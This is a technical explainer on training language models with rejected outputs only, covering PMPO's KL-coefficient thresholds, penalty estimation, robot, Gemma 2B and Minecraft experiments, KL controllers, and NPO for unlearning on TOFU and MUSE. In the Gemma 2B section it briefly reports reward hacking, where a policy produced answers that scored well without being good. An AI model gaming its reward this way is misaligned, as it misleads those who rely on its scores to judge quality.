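When β is 0, this is the rule for gradient ascent from the previous section. When β is 1, the current probabilities drop out, and every logit except the rejected one rises in proportion to the output's probability under the reference. The most likely output still gains on the others, but at a steady rate. Only when β is above 1 can the update stop one output from taking all the probability. The current probability then enters with a minus sign, so the logit of an output that has gained too much rises more slowly or starts to fall.

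At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so β cancels out of the formula. The first small step is therefore the same for any value of β, including zero, and the penalty takes effect only once the policy has moved.

The next table shows the probabilities that A, B and C approach if training continues indefinitely in very small steps, starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with C rejected. The threshold for the KL coefficient is 5.

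| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 |

When β is 1.25 or below, the penalty only slows the collapse onto A. Between 1.25 and 5, the log-probability of C falls without limit and the objective never stops improving, but the probabilities of A and B settle at stable values. A gets a larger share relative to B than it has in the reference, and the excess shrinks as β approaches 5. At 5, the result is exactly the reference with C removed. Above 5, the ratio of A to B still matches the reference, but C keeps some probability, and a very large β leaves the policy almost identical to the reference.

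A β below the threshold does more harm to good outputs that are rare. Suppose B's 0.3 is split between two good outputs, B with 0.25 and D with 0.05. At β = 2, A gets 0.75, B gets 0.25 and D gets nothing. D keeps some probability only if β is above roughly 2.9, and it gets its full share of 0.0625 only at β = 5. A developer who checked only the most common answers would not notice that D had lost probability.

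The speed at which the rejected output disappears can also be a misleading way to compare values of β. At β = 2, which distorts the other outputs, C's probability eventually shrinks exponentially. At β = 5, which preserves them, C's coefficient is zero, so nothing pushes against C in particular, and its probability shrinks more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

### Where the missing positive information comes from

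At β = 1/Z, the coefficients of all rejected outputs are zero, and what remains is

J(π) = [(1 − Z)/Z] · Σ q(y) · log π(y).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the objective for imitating the reference's accepted outputs, where the derivation began. In the example, it equals 2.5 · log π(A) + 1.5 · log π(B), although nobody labelled A or B as good.

The information about A and B comes from the penalty. Minimising a forward KL divergence means imitating everything the reference produces, good and bad. The rejection term subtracts the bad part, leaving imitation of the good part. So even when PMPO trains only on rejected outputs, it relies on the assumption that the reference's outputs are acceptable unless somebody has rejected them.

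Under that assumption, the right β depends on how often the labeller rejects outputs. Suppose the labeller notices only half the time that C is bad. The rejected dataset still contains only copies of C, but Z is now 0.1 and the derivation gives β = 10. The resulting policy produces C with probability 0.111, the same as if it had been trained on the accepted data. Because the rejected outputs look the same as when C is always rejected, the developer has to know or guess how many outputs the labeller looked at.

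The derivation also assumes that the rejected outputs are samples from the reference. If they come from another model or a person, the objective is bounded only if β is at least t(y)/π_ref(y) for every output y, where t(y) is the output's share of the rejected data. An answer that makes up a tenth of the rejected data but has a probability of one in 100,000 under the reference would require a β of at least 10,000. Improbable rejected answers are as much of a problem here as under plain gradient ascent, because a penalty strong enough to control them would prevent almost any other change. Other methods get their positive information from sources other than the penalty, and a later section shows how subtracting a baseline from the reward can replace it.

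### Why the forward direction

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the target q the "filtered model" and shows that, of all policies that never produce a bad output, it is the closest to the original model in reverse KL.

The standard objective, average reward minus a reverse KL penalty, also leads to the filtered model, but only as its coefficient shrinks towards zero. This is why "Sydney" disappeared and the other two cities kept their proportions when β was 0.1 in the first section. In PMPO, β must be at least 1/Z to remove C without distorting the rest. Both coefficients multiply a KL penalty, but a developer who used the standard objective's small values in PMPO would push the model towards collapse. The two objectives differ in this way because the standard objective's reward is bounded and PMPO's rejection term is not.

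Dymetman points out that a language model can't be trained directly towards the filtered model with reverse KL. The filtered model gives bad outputs a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does, so the reverse KL from any ordinary language model to the filtered model is infinite. The forward KL is finite, and minimising it, as PMPO's derivation does, is the same as imitating accepted outputs.

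Shrinking the coefficient of the standard objective to approach the filtered model has a different weakness. Dymetman illustrates it with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy produces valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps the three in the right proportions. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When the coefficient is below about 0.06, the concentrated policy scores better on the standard objective. The first policy scores much better on forward KL, with a divergence from the filtered model of 0.07, compared with 0.91 for the concentrated policy. The choice of objective matters because a real network can rarely match the filtered model exactly, so training has to end with an imperfect policy.

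Rejection-only training with PMPO depends on the direction of the KL penalty. As a rejected output's probability goes to zero, the forward KL grows without limit and can offset the objective's gain from lowering that probability. The reverse KL stays finite, so using it instead would leave the objective with no upper bound for any β.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) did reverse the direction. It introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns inside a simulation of its environment and was the first to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone. Dreamer 4 uses PMPO with β = 0.3, far below any threshold discussed here. But it gives equal weight to accepted and rejected actions, so half of its training signal comes from actions whose probability should increase. Its success is evidence that PMPO works with both kinds of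 label, and gives little reason to try such a small coefficient with rejected outputs alone.

### Estimating the penalty

All of this assumes the penalty is the exact forward KL, but developers of language models have to estimate it from answers sampled from the reference model.

The direct estimate, the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities over such answers, is correct on average, but it is useless if the only answers available are the rejected ones. For a single rejected answer y_r, the two terms of the objective then combine into

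−log π(y_r) + β · log π(y_r) = (β − 1) · log π(y_r),

plus a constant. With β below 1, this is gradient ascent with a smaller step. With β above 1, training makes the rejected answer more likely. In neither case does the penalty carry any information about other answers.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this by computing as much of the divergence as they can exactly. A language model writes one token at a time, so the KL divergence between two models' answers is a sum over positions. At each position, it takes the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, averaged over the ways the reference might have begun the answer. Both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the divergence at a given position needs no sampling. Only the beginning of the answer does, and a sampled answer supplies a beginning for each of its positions:

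KL(π_ref, π) ≈ Σ KL( π_ref(· | x, y₁ … y_{i−1}), π(· | x, y₁ … y_{i−1}) ),

with the sum running over the positions i of an answer drawn from the reference.

This penalty covers the alternatives to each token of the sampled answer, even when that answer is rejected. In the Australian example, if the answer sampled from the reference is "Sydney" and the labeller rejects it, the exact penalty still includes the reference's probabilities for Canberra and Melbourne. When β is about 1.5, which is 1/Z for that prompt, the policy moves towards 73% for Canberra and 27% for Melbourne.

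In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) studied the same kind of per-token estimate for reverse KL, where the answers come from the policy. They proved that it is correct on average, is never negative, and varies no more from sample to sample than the direct estimate. It adds little computation, because the model already computes the next-token probabilities to write the answer. For a small GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, both estimates averaged 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the per-token estimate and 0.16 for the direct one. A widely used alternative, designed so that its value is always positive, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

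The per-token estimate also made training steadier. Amini and colleagues repeated a reinforcement learning run five times with each estimate. Reward and divergence varied widely between runs with the direct estimate, while every run with the per-token estimate reached a high reward at a reasonable divergence. They then trained 18 models with each estimate, using penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the per-token estimate. These runs rewarded good outputs, which limited the damage a noisy penalty could do. In rejection-only training, the penalty is the only source of positive information, so errors in it are likely to matter more.

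Even if the penalty is calculated exactly at each position, it covers only the contexts that bad answers pass through when all the sampled answers are rejected ones. A good answer that begins differently then has no protection beyond its first few tokens. Drawing more answers from the reference helps, and they don't need labels, because the penalty applies to good and bad answers alike. In a robotics experiment where exact probabilities weren't available, Abdolmaleki and colleagues relied on a large amount of unlabelled data instead. They also warn that learning from negative feedback is feasible only with a correct KL term, and the poster lists the need for an accurate estimate as a limitation of the method.

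Reusing a fixed set of rejected answers makes training less stable. Deep into a long answer, the exact context almost never occurs twice, so the only label there is a rejection of one token. If the penalty is computed on that same answer, the token's coefficient is β times its reference probability, minus 1. At β = 2, this is negative for every token with a reference probability below one half, and repeated training keeps pushing the probabilities of those tokens toward zero. Fresh samples reduce the problem because each context comes up only briefly, and its effect on the network mixes with that of similar contexts that led to good answers. The 1/Z threshold describes this average over fresh samples, so a developer who trains for many passes over a small dataset may need a considerably larger β.

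## How sensitive PMPO proved to the KL coefficient

In theory, a β below the threshold distorts the policy or lets it collapse, and one far above it leaves the policy almost unchanged. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on synthetic functions, simulated robots, recorded robot data and a small language model. They trained on accepted outputs, rejected outputs and both, and varied β for the simulated robots and the language model.

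When both kinds of label are available, a weight α sets the balance between them:

J(π) = α · Σ q(y) · log π(y) − (1 − α) · Σ t(y) · log π(y) − β · KL(π_ref, π),

where q and t are again the distributions of accepted and rejected outputs. With α = 0 this is the rejection-only objective from the previous section. Except where they note otherwise, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set β to 2 for rejected outputs alone, to 0.5 for both kinds with α = 0.5, and to 0 for accepted outputs alone.

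### Synthetic functions

In the simplest test, the policy received no prompt. At each step it drew four points, and a mathematical function scored them, with zero as the best possible score. The better two counted as accepted and the worse two as rejected. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used Sphere, Rosenbrock and Schwefel, three standard test functions for optimisation algorithms.

All three versions of PMPO optimised the functions, including the one that learned only from the two worse points. DPO, which compared the best point with the worst, did about as well as the version of PMPO that used both kinds of label.

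The rejection-only result depends on refreshing the reference, since training against a fixed one only reweights points that the original policy already proposes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the reference with the current policy every N steps so that small improvements could build on each other, but they don't give N. They refreshed the reference this way in every experiment except robot stacking. The results on the synthetic functions show that rejection-only training can work at β = 2, but not whether it works at other values.

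### The sweep on simulated robots

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as making a humanoid stand, walk or run. The labels for actions come from a second network, trained alongside the policy, that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action. For each state, the reference policy generates four actions, and the two with the lowest estimates count as rejected.

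With the default coefficients, PMPO matched or beat its predecessor, MPO, and the rejection-only version also performed well. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then trained with β at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2:

- With rejected actions alone, performance was highly sensitive to β. Effective learning needed a value above 1, and training with no penalty could collapse quickly.
- With accepted actions alone, β made little difference.
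- With both, the policy could learn over a wider range of values, but the best performance across all tasks needed more than about 0.5.

The default for both kinds of label is exactly 0.5, so it lies at the edge of the range that the sweep recommends.

### Comparing the sweep with the predicted threshold

When two of every four samples are rejected, the rejected share Z is one half, so the predicted threshold for the KL coefficient is 1/Z = 2. The default coefficient for training on rejected outputs alone is also 2.

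Ranking makes the labels noisy, because an action's label depends on the other three actions in its group. The worst possible action is always in the bottom two. An action better than 30% of those sampled from the reference is in the bottom two 78% of the time, and a median action half the time. The highest rejection rate is therefore 1 and the average is 0.5, so the predicted threshold is still 2.

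In the sweep, a lower value was enough. If 1.5 is high enough, as the description of the results implies, training becomes stable somewhere between 1 and 1.5. This is compatible with the theory, in which a β between 1 and the threshold can still stop one output from taking all the probability.

At β = 1.5, only actions with a rejection rate above 75% have a negative coefficient. These are roughly the worst third of the reference's actions, and a robot loses nothing if their probabilities fall to zero. The remaining actions may end up in the wrong proportions, but this would hardly affect the average reward that the sweep measured, because a robot needs only one good action in each state. A language model could also keep a high average reward after losing its less common good answers, but its users would be more likely to notice the loss.

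The boundary near 1 has a further explanation for the policies that produced a Gaussian distribution rather than choosing from a list of discrete actions. A Gaussian has only a mean and a spread for each part of the action, so it can't remove one bad action without affecting nearby ones. The coefficients of all actions in the PMPO objective add up to β − 1. When β is below 1, this total is negative, and a Gaussian policy can improve the objective forever by spreading out, which lowers the probability density everywhere. When β is exactly 1, it can usually still improve the objective forever by moving its mean further and further from the rejected actions.

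DPO also had trouble with Gaussian policies. It worked only when its own parameter, which restrains the policy only implicitly, was set to 20, and even then it learned slowly and ended with worse policies. It performed well with discrete actions. The form of the policy can therefore matter as much as the coefficient, and a value that works for a robot's Gaussian policy may not suit a language model.

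None of these experiments tests whether the threshold depends on Z, because the rejection-only runs on simulated robots always rejected half the samples. The closest is a comparison in which Abdolmaleki and colleagues used only the best and worst of the four actions, which lowered the rejected share from one half to one quarter. Results were about the same, but those runs also learned from accepted actions, which makes β less important. With rejected actions alone, the predicted threshold would have doubled from 2 to 4, so sweeping β in that setting would have tested the formula directly.

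### Robot stacking from recorded data

In the RGB Stacking benchmark, a simulated robot arm must use camera images to stack red, green and blue objects of varying shapes. The policy learned only from 140,000 recorded episodes from an earlier reinforcement learning run, which had continued until it stopped improving. The reference policy stayed fixed throughout training.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on all 140,000 recorded episodes and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000. They labelled an action as accepted if it did better than expected in that state, and as rejected otherwise. Each state had only one recorded action, so no state had both an accepted and a rejected action to compare. They then trained policies on different combinations of three terms: imitating all the episodes, raising the probability of accepted actions, and lowering the probability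 of rejected ones.

| Terms in the objective | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 24 |
| Accepted and imitation | 26 |
| Accepted | 27 |
| Rejected and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted, rejected and imitation | 93 |

The imitation term plays the part of the forward KL penalty, with the recording serving as a large set of samples from the reference.

Adding rejected actions more than tripled the reward from imitation, while adding accepted ones hardly changed it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain that the first 40,000 episodes contain few good actions to accept and many bad ones to reject. They say they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and it might be weaker in more natural settings.

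The run with a reward of 77 had no accepted labels, but it did not train on rejected outputs alone. The policy also imitated the other 100,000 episodes, which came from later in the original run, when the robot had presumably become much better at stacking, so it had plenty of good behaviour to learn from. The value function used to produce the labels had also learned from the rewards in all 140,000 episodes.

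The results don't include a comparison with imitating the last 100,000 episodes alone. This comparison matters because, in the theory, a penalty at the threshold has the same effect as deleting the rejected data and imitating the rest. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from making bad actions less likely and how much could have been achieved by discarding the early episodes.

This experiment did not sweep β. If each term is an average over its own data, as in the formula, the threshold is the total number of actions divided by the number of rejected ones. If all episodes are equally long and every action in the first 40,000 counted as rejected, the threshold would be 140,000/40,000 = 3.5. It would be higher if some of those actions were accepted. The default of 2 is below 3.5, yet the policy still learned well, perhaps because it saw similar states in the later episodes,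 where nothing counteracted the imitation term.

### Gemma 2B

For the language model experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They made one pass through 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in about 4,000 steps of 128 prompts each. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and ranked them with a reward model trained to predict human preferences. The bottom two counted as rejected.

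All three versions raised the reward, and the version with both kinds of label learned fastest. Training on rejected answers alone was stable only with a large enough penalty. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the condition as β > 1 − α, meaning the penalty must have more weight than the rejection term. This requires a β above 1 for rejected answers alone and above 0.5 for both kinds of label with equal weight, the same value as in the robot sweep. Training on accepted answers alone was stable at any β.

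They describe the condition β > 1 − α as a prediction of their derivation, but the derivation leads to a stricter one. By the same arithmetic as in the previous section, the objective with both kinds of label has an upper bound only if β is at least (1 − α)/Z. With half the answers rejected, β must be at least 2 for rejected answers alone and at least 1 for both kinds of label, twice the reported values. The condition β > 1 − α does describe where these runs stopped failing, but like the advice on the poster, it guarantees an upper bound only if the labeller rejects everything.

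Anyone copying a coefficient from the paper also has to check which formula it belongs to. An appendix multiplies the penalty by 1 − α as well as by β, so β = 1 there corresponds to β = 0.5 in the main text when α = 0.5. The appendix formula also has the wrong sign on the penalty and, taken literally, would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

The comparison of coefficients used the reward model's score on the training prompts. That score can reveal a collapse, because a broken model's answers score badly, but it measures quality poorly once the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers to held-out prompts with those of the original Gemma, and the trained models won more often. The version with both kinds of label improved fastest but got worse partway through training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute this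 to reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good.

A larger β might not have prevented this. The penalty limits the policy's total distance from the original model only if the reference is frozen. If the reference is refreshed, the penalty limits only how far the policy has moved since the last refresh, so many small moves in the same direction can still take it far from the original model.

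### Whether a larger β is always safe

Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that a higher β generally helps with negative feedback, and that PMPO is "fairly insensitive to the exact choice" once β is large enough. For rejection-only training, the evidence in the robot sweep comes from only two values of β, 1.5 and 2. The sweep stops at the value above which the theory predicts slower learning.

The loss in output quality from a larger β can be calculated for the two-out-of-four labels. If r is the chance that an output is labeled rejected, the best policy for β of 2 or more multiplies the output's probability under the reference by (β − 2r)/(β − 1). At β = 2, the best output becomes twice as likely, the median output keeps its probability and the worst output's probability falls to zero. The next table shows the average rank of the new policy's outputs, measured as the share of the reference's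 outputs that they beat, which is 50% before training.

| β | Average rank after one full round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 11 | 52% |

The gain is 20/(β − 1) percentage points. If the developer refreshes the reference after each full round, training with a β of 11 takes roughly ten times as many rounds as training with a β of 2 to make the same progress. If the reference is frozen, the gains don't accumulate, and the policy never exceeds 52%.

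These figures assume that training converges before each refresh. With more frequent refreshing, β matters less, because the penalty has no effect until the policy has moved away from the reference. Refreshing the reference after every step would remove the penalty entirely, so even a β of 1,000 would neither slow learning nor stabilize it. Since the runs with β at 1 or below failed, N must have been large enough in the robot experiments for the penalty to have some effect. Without knowing N, readers can't tell how much of the apparent insensitivity to β comes from PMPO and how much from the refresh schedule.

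In work that did not use PMPO, Lambert and collaborators trained agents to work in a computer terminal and found that a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. Unlike a model trained on rejected outputs alone, those agents also had successful attempts to learn from.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent from the previous section, is a harder test of PMPO. Hafner and colleagues first trained its policy to imitate recorded human play, then improved it inside the agent's own simulation of the game. A separate part of the network predicts how much reward will follow from each state. PMPO accepts actions that do at least as well as this prediction and rejects the rest. It uses only the sign of the difference, which suits an agent with many tasks because those with large rewards can't outweigh those with small ones.

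They reversed the KL direction to keep the policy within the range of reasonable behaviour. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. It did better than the same agent before training in the simulation, and the advantage was larger for harder goals.

Dreamer 4's β of 0.3 is below the 0.5 that Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend for both kinds of label. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the papers compute the KL divergence in opposite directions, and several other features of Dreamer 4 make training more stable. The reference is a frozen copy of the imitation policy, so the penalty limits the total drift from human play. Training in the simulation updates only the small output networks that choose actions and predict rewards, not the large network beneath them. The simulated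 actions also come from the current policy, so training pushes less against a rejected action as that action becomes rare.

Hafner and colleagues found the balance between the three terms "highly robust in practice", which they attribute to all three having the same unit, the nat (the unit of natural logarithms of probabilities). This explanation is at best incomplete, because the terms of the original PMPO objective are also in nats, and its rejection-only version was highly sensitive to β. Hafner and colleagues also give no results for other coefficients, so their claim of robustness rests on their experience. Their comparisons cover the design of the simulation and the effect of training in it.

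Other developers may simply copy the values. *Dreamer V4*, an independent reimplementation by vijayabhaskar-ev, keeps α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and the reverse KL. Its full training loop for this stage is unfinished, so it provides no evidence yet on whether these are good choices.

### Fixed coefficients and controllers

All the PMPO runs used a fixed β. The main alternative is to choose a target for the KL divergence and adjust β during training to reach it. Lambert traces this approach in language models to Ziegler and colleagues, who published the first work on training them from human feedback in 2019. Their controller measures the relative error

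e = (KL − target)/target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 · e. If the policy has drifted too far, β grows and pulls it back. If it has stayed too close, β shrinks. Runs with different random seeds end up at the same distance from the reference, which makes them easier to compare.

The original paper on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used an older version that doubled or halved β when the divergence moved away from its target. Later work on reinforcement learning with constraints used PID controllers, which also respond to how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

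According to Lambert, most developers have since gone back to a small fixed coefficient or none. Open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, uses 0.05, and TRL, another training library, no longer includes its adaptive controller. Some recent projects still adjust β. For example, *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair software, uses PPO with a frozen reference and a target divergence of 0.1.

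A controller that adjusts β could help with rejection-only training, where the right β depends on the rejected share, which the developer may not know. Ziegler and colleagues' controller can change β by at most 2% per update, so it needs about 35 updates to double β and about 116 to raise it from 0.2 to 2. In the three-output example, unrestrained gradient ascent gave output A nearly all the probability in five large steps. If β starts small, the model may therefore collapse before the controller raises β enough to prevent it.

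The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Most controllers in language model training measure reverse KL. In the three-output example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C is rejected. PMPO then settles at the following reverse KL divergences.

| β | Share of A and B when training settles | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 or less | 1 and 0 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.29 |
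| 2 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.556 and 0.333 | 0.03 |

The best result, at β = 5, has almost the same reverse KL as the distorted one at β = 2. A target of 0.22 would lead the controller to a β of about 5, but a target of 0.29 would lead it to 1.5. The policy can never reach a divergence above 0.69, so with any higher target the controller would keep lowering β, and A would end up with all the probability.

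A controller that measures forward KL, the divergence in PMPO's own penalty, avoids this failure. At any β up to 5, the probability of C shrinks towards zero and the forward KL eventually exceeds any target. The controller therefore raises β until it is above 5, where A and B keep their original proportions. The developer doesn't need to know the rejected share, but some of C remains, and the target determines how much.

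With many prompts, the controller responds only to the average divergence. If β is below the threshold for even one prompt, that prompt can push the average up indefinitely, so in a long enough run the controller would raise β to the level needed for the prompt with the smallest rejected share. Prompts on which most answers are bad would then hardly improve.

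## Negative preference optimization: a push that fades as the output is forgotten

PMPO uses a KL penalty to hold the policy close to a reference, and the penalty's coefficient has to suit the share of outputs that labellers reject. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less on a rejected output as that output becomes less likely, and it has no KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues designed it for machine unlearning, where the rejected outputs are the texts to forget.

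### How gradient ascent fails at unlearning

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and the ideal result is a model trained only on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

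TOFU has two main scores. Model utility combines nine measures of how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. For each forgotten question, it takes the ratio of the probabilities of several wrong answers to that of a correct one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models, and the score is the test's p-value. A score of 1 means the test finds no difference between the models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. High scores are easier to reach on the smallest task, which has only 40 questions, because the test is less likely to detect a difference in a small sample.

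They started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which they had trained on all 200 authors. Under gradient ascent, model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that was never trained on text about an author. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it never reached 0.05. The timing of the peak followed no clear pattern, which makes it hard for developers to stop training there.

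Adding a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the retain set, did not prevent the decline in forget quality. A KL penalty on the retain set's prompts did not bring forget quality above 0.05 on the two larger tasks either, though Zhang and colleagues tried only a coefficient of 1. A larger coefficient would still not have bounded the objective as PMPO's penalty can, because the penalty covers different prompts from those in the forget set. It protects the model only to the extent that both sets of prompts rely on the same weights.

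### The loss and its weight

Deleting the chosen answer from the DPO loss and multiplying by 2/β_NPO gives

L_NPO = (2/β_NPO) · log( 1 + [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]^β_NPO ),

averaged over the forget set. The reference policy is the model before unlearning. The gradient of this loss is the gradient ascent direction, ∇log π(y | x), multiplied by

W = 2π(y | x)^β_NPO / [π(y | x)^β_NPO + π_ref(y | x)^β_NPO].

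At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and W is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. W then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate that depends on β_NPO.

| Probability relative to the reference | W at β_NPO = 0.1 | W at β_NPO = 0.5 | W at β_NPO = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| One millionth | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

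As β_NPO approaches zero, both powers in the formula approach 1, so W does too, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. A larger β_NPO restrains training more, as a larger β does in PMPO, but β_NPO doesn't have to exceed a threshold, because the loss can't fall below zero for any positive value.

Zhang and colleagues present this lower bound as one reason for NPO's stability. However, the loss reaches zero only when the answer's probability does, so the bound doesn't stop training before then. The model is protected because training approaches that point slowly.

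Unlikelihood training, an older method for stopping language models from repeating themselves, also pushes less as the unwanted output becomes less likely. It minimises −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability, and its gradient is the gradient ascent direction multiplied by p/(1 − p). This weight depends on the token's current probability, whereas NPO's depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01, unlikelihood training gives it a weight of about 0.01 and barely changes its probability. NPO initially gives a one-token answer with the same probability a weight of 1. NPO therefore has no initial protection in the case where gradient ascent does the most damage, when the rejected output was already improbable.

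### The same path at a slower speed

The NPO loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other outputs. The three-output example shows the consequence, again with C as the rejected output and with a step size of 1.

| Method | A after five steps | B | C | Steps until C falls to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.0001 | 5 |
| NPO, β_NPO = 0.1 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.0003 | 6 |
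| NPO, β_NPO = 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.176 | 0.004 | about 26 |
| NPO, β_NPO = 1 | 0.749 | 0.238 | 0.013 | about 550 |

NPO multiplies the change in every logit by the same number, W, so it alters the size of each step but not its direction. With small steps, the policy passes through the same probabilities as under gradient ascent, only later. After five steps, NPO with β_NPO = 1 looks far healthier than gradient ascent, but by the time C has fallen to 0.0001, A has about 95% of the probability under every method in the table. PMPO's β, by contrast, changes where training ends up.

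The delay is still useful. With gradient ascent, a developer who wants to stop when C reaches 0.01 has to pick the right moment within two or three steps. With β_NPO = 1, stopping a few steps late makes little difference.

When there are many rejected answers, NPO also changes the direction of training. Each answer has its own weight W, so the answers that the model has already forgotten contribute little to the gradient, and those it has not yet forgotten dominate. Gradient ascent keeps pushing down the probability of all of them, and in a neural network each push also affects other answers.

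### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression (a simple classifier that chooses between two labels), NPO departs from the original model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. In a long run, taking ten times as many steps moves a logit about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but adds only about 2.3/β_NPO to its movement under NPO. This addition is 2.3 at β_NPO = 1 and 23 at β_NPO = 0.1, so the guarantee is much weaker when β_NPO is small.

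The proof assumes two labels, at least as many input features as forgotten examples, and forgotten examples that have almost nothing in common. These assumptions remove most of what makes rejection-only training dangerous in a language model. With two labels, probability taken from one can only move to the other, so it can't concentrate on the wrong alternative. Examples with almost nothing in common barely interfere with one another. The theorem also measures distance by the change in the model's predictions on the forget set, so it doesn't show how much damage training does on other inputs.

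It also assumes plain gradient descent, but the TOFU experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If W shrank for every answer at once, AdamW would gradually enlarge the steps again and undo part of the fading. The TOFU runs were probably too short for this to matter much, at about 125 steps on the 10% task.

### Results on TOFU, and the part played by the retain loss

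In the TOFU experiments, NPO's forget quality rose over several epochs and then levelled off, whereas gradient ascent's peaked and then crashed. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that made the model forget successfully while keeping most of its utility. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, as a model that had never read about them would.

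Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the epoch where each had its best forget quality. A developer can't choose that epoch, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to replace. This selection probably overstates gradient ascent's performance more than NPO's, because gradient ascent performed well only briefly.

The forward KL divergence from the original model on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO. Some earlier methods deliberately maximised a KL divergence on the forget set, which these results suggest is a mistake. A model that has forgotten an author should still write ordinary sentences, so its predictions shouldn't be as different as possible from the original's.

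When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task, utility rose throughout. Surprisingly, forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2, and then fell. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Larger forget sets needed a higher retain weight. With equal weights on the two terms, forget quality on a 50% task was only about 0.001. A retain weight of 5 raised it above 0.05, and a weight of 12 did the same when the model had to forget 90% of the authors. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. For these larger tasks, they measured forgetting on the usual 10% of authors as a stand-in for the whole forget set.

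A retain loss trains the model on good examples, so these successes don't show that NPO works with rejected outputs alone. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran NPO at β_NPO = 0.1 with and without a retain loss. They used the 5% TOFU task and MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows model utility for TOFU and, for MUSE, a score from 0 to 100 for knowledge the model should have kept.

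| Task | Before unlearning | NPO alone | NPO with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-2 7B | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| MUSE News | 54.6 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| MUSE Books | 69.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

NPO alone ruined the model in three of the four cases and nearly did so in the fourth. Forget quality doesn't reflect this damage. For Llama-2 7B, it was 0.96 with NPO alone and only 0.22 with the retain loss added, so the retain loss doesn't always improve forgetting, although it did in the earlier sweep.

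### Long answers and SimNPO

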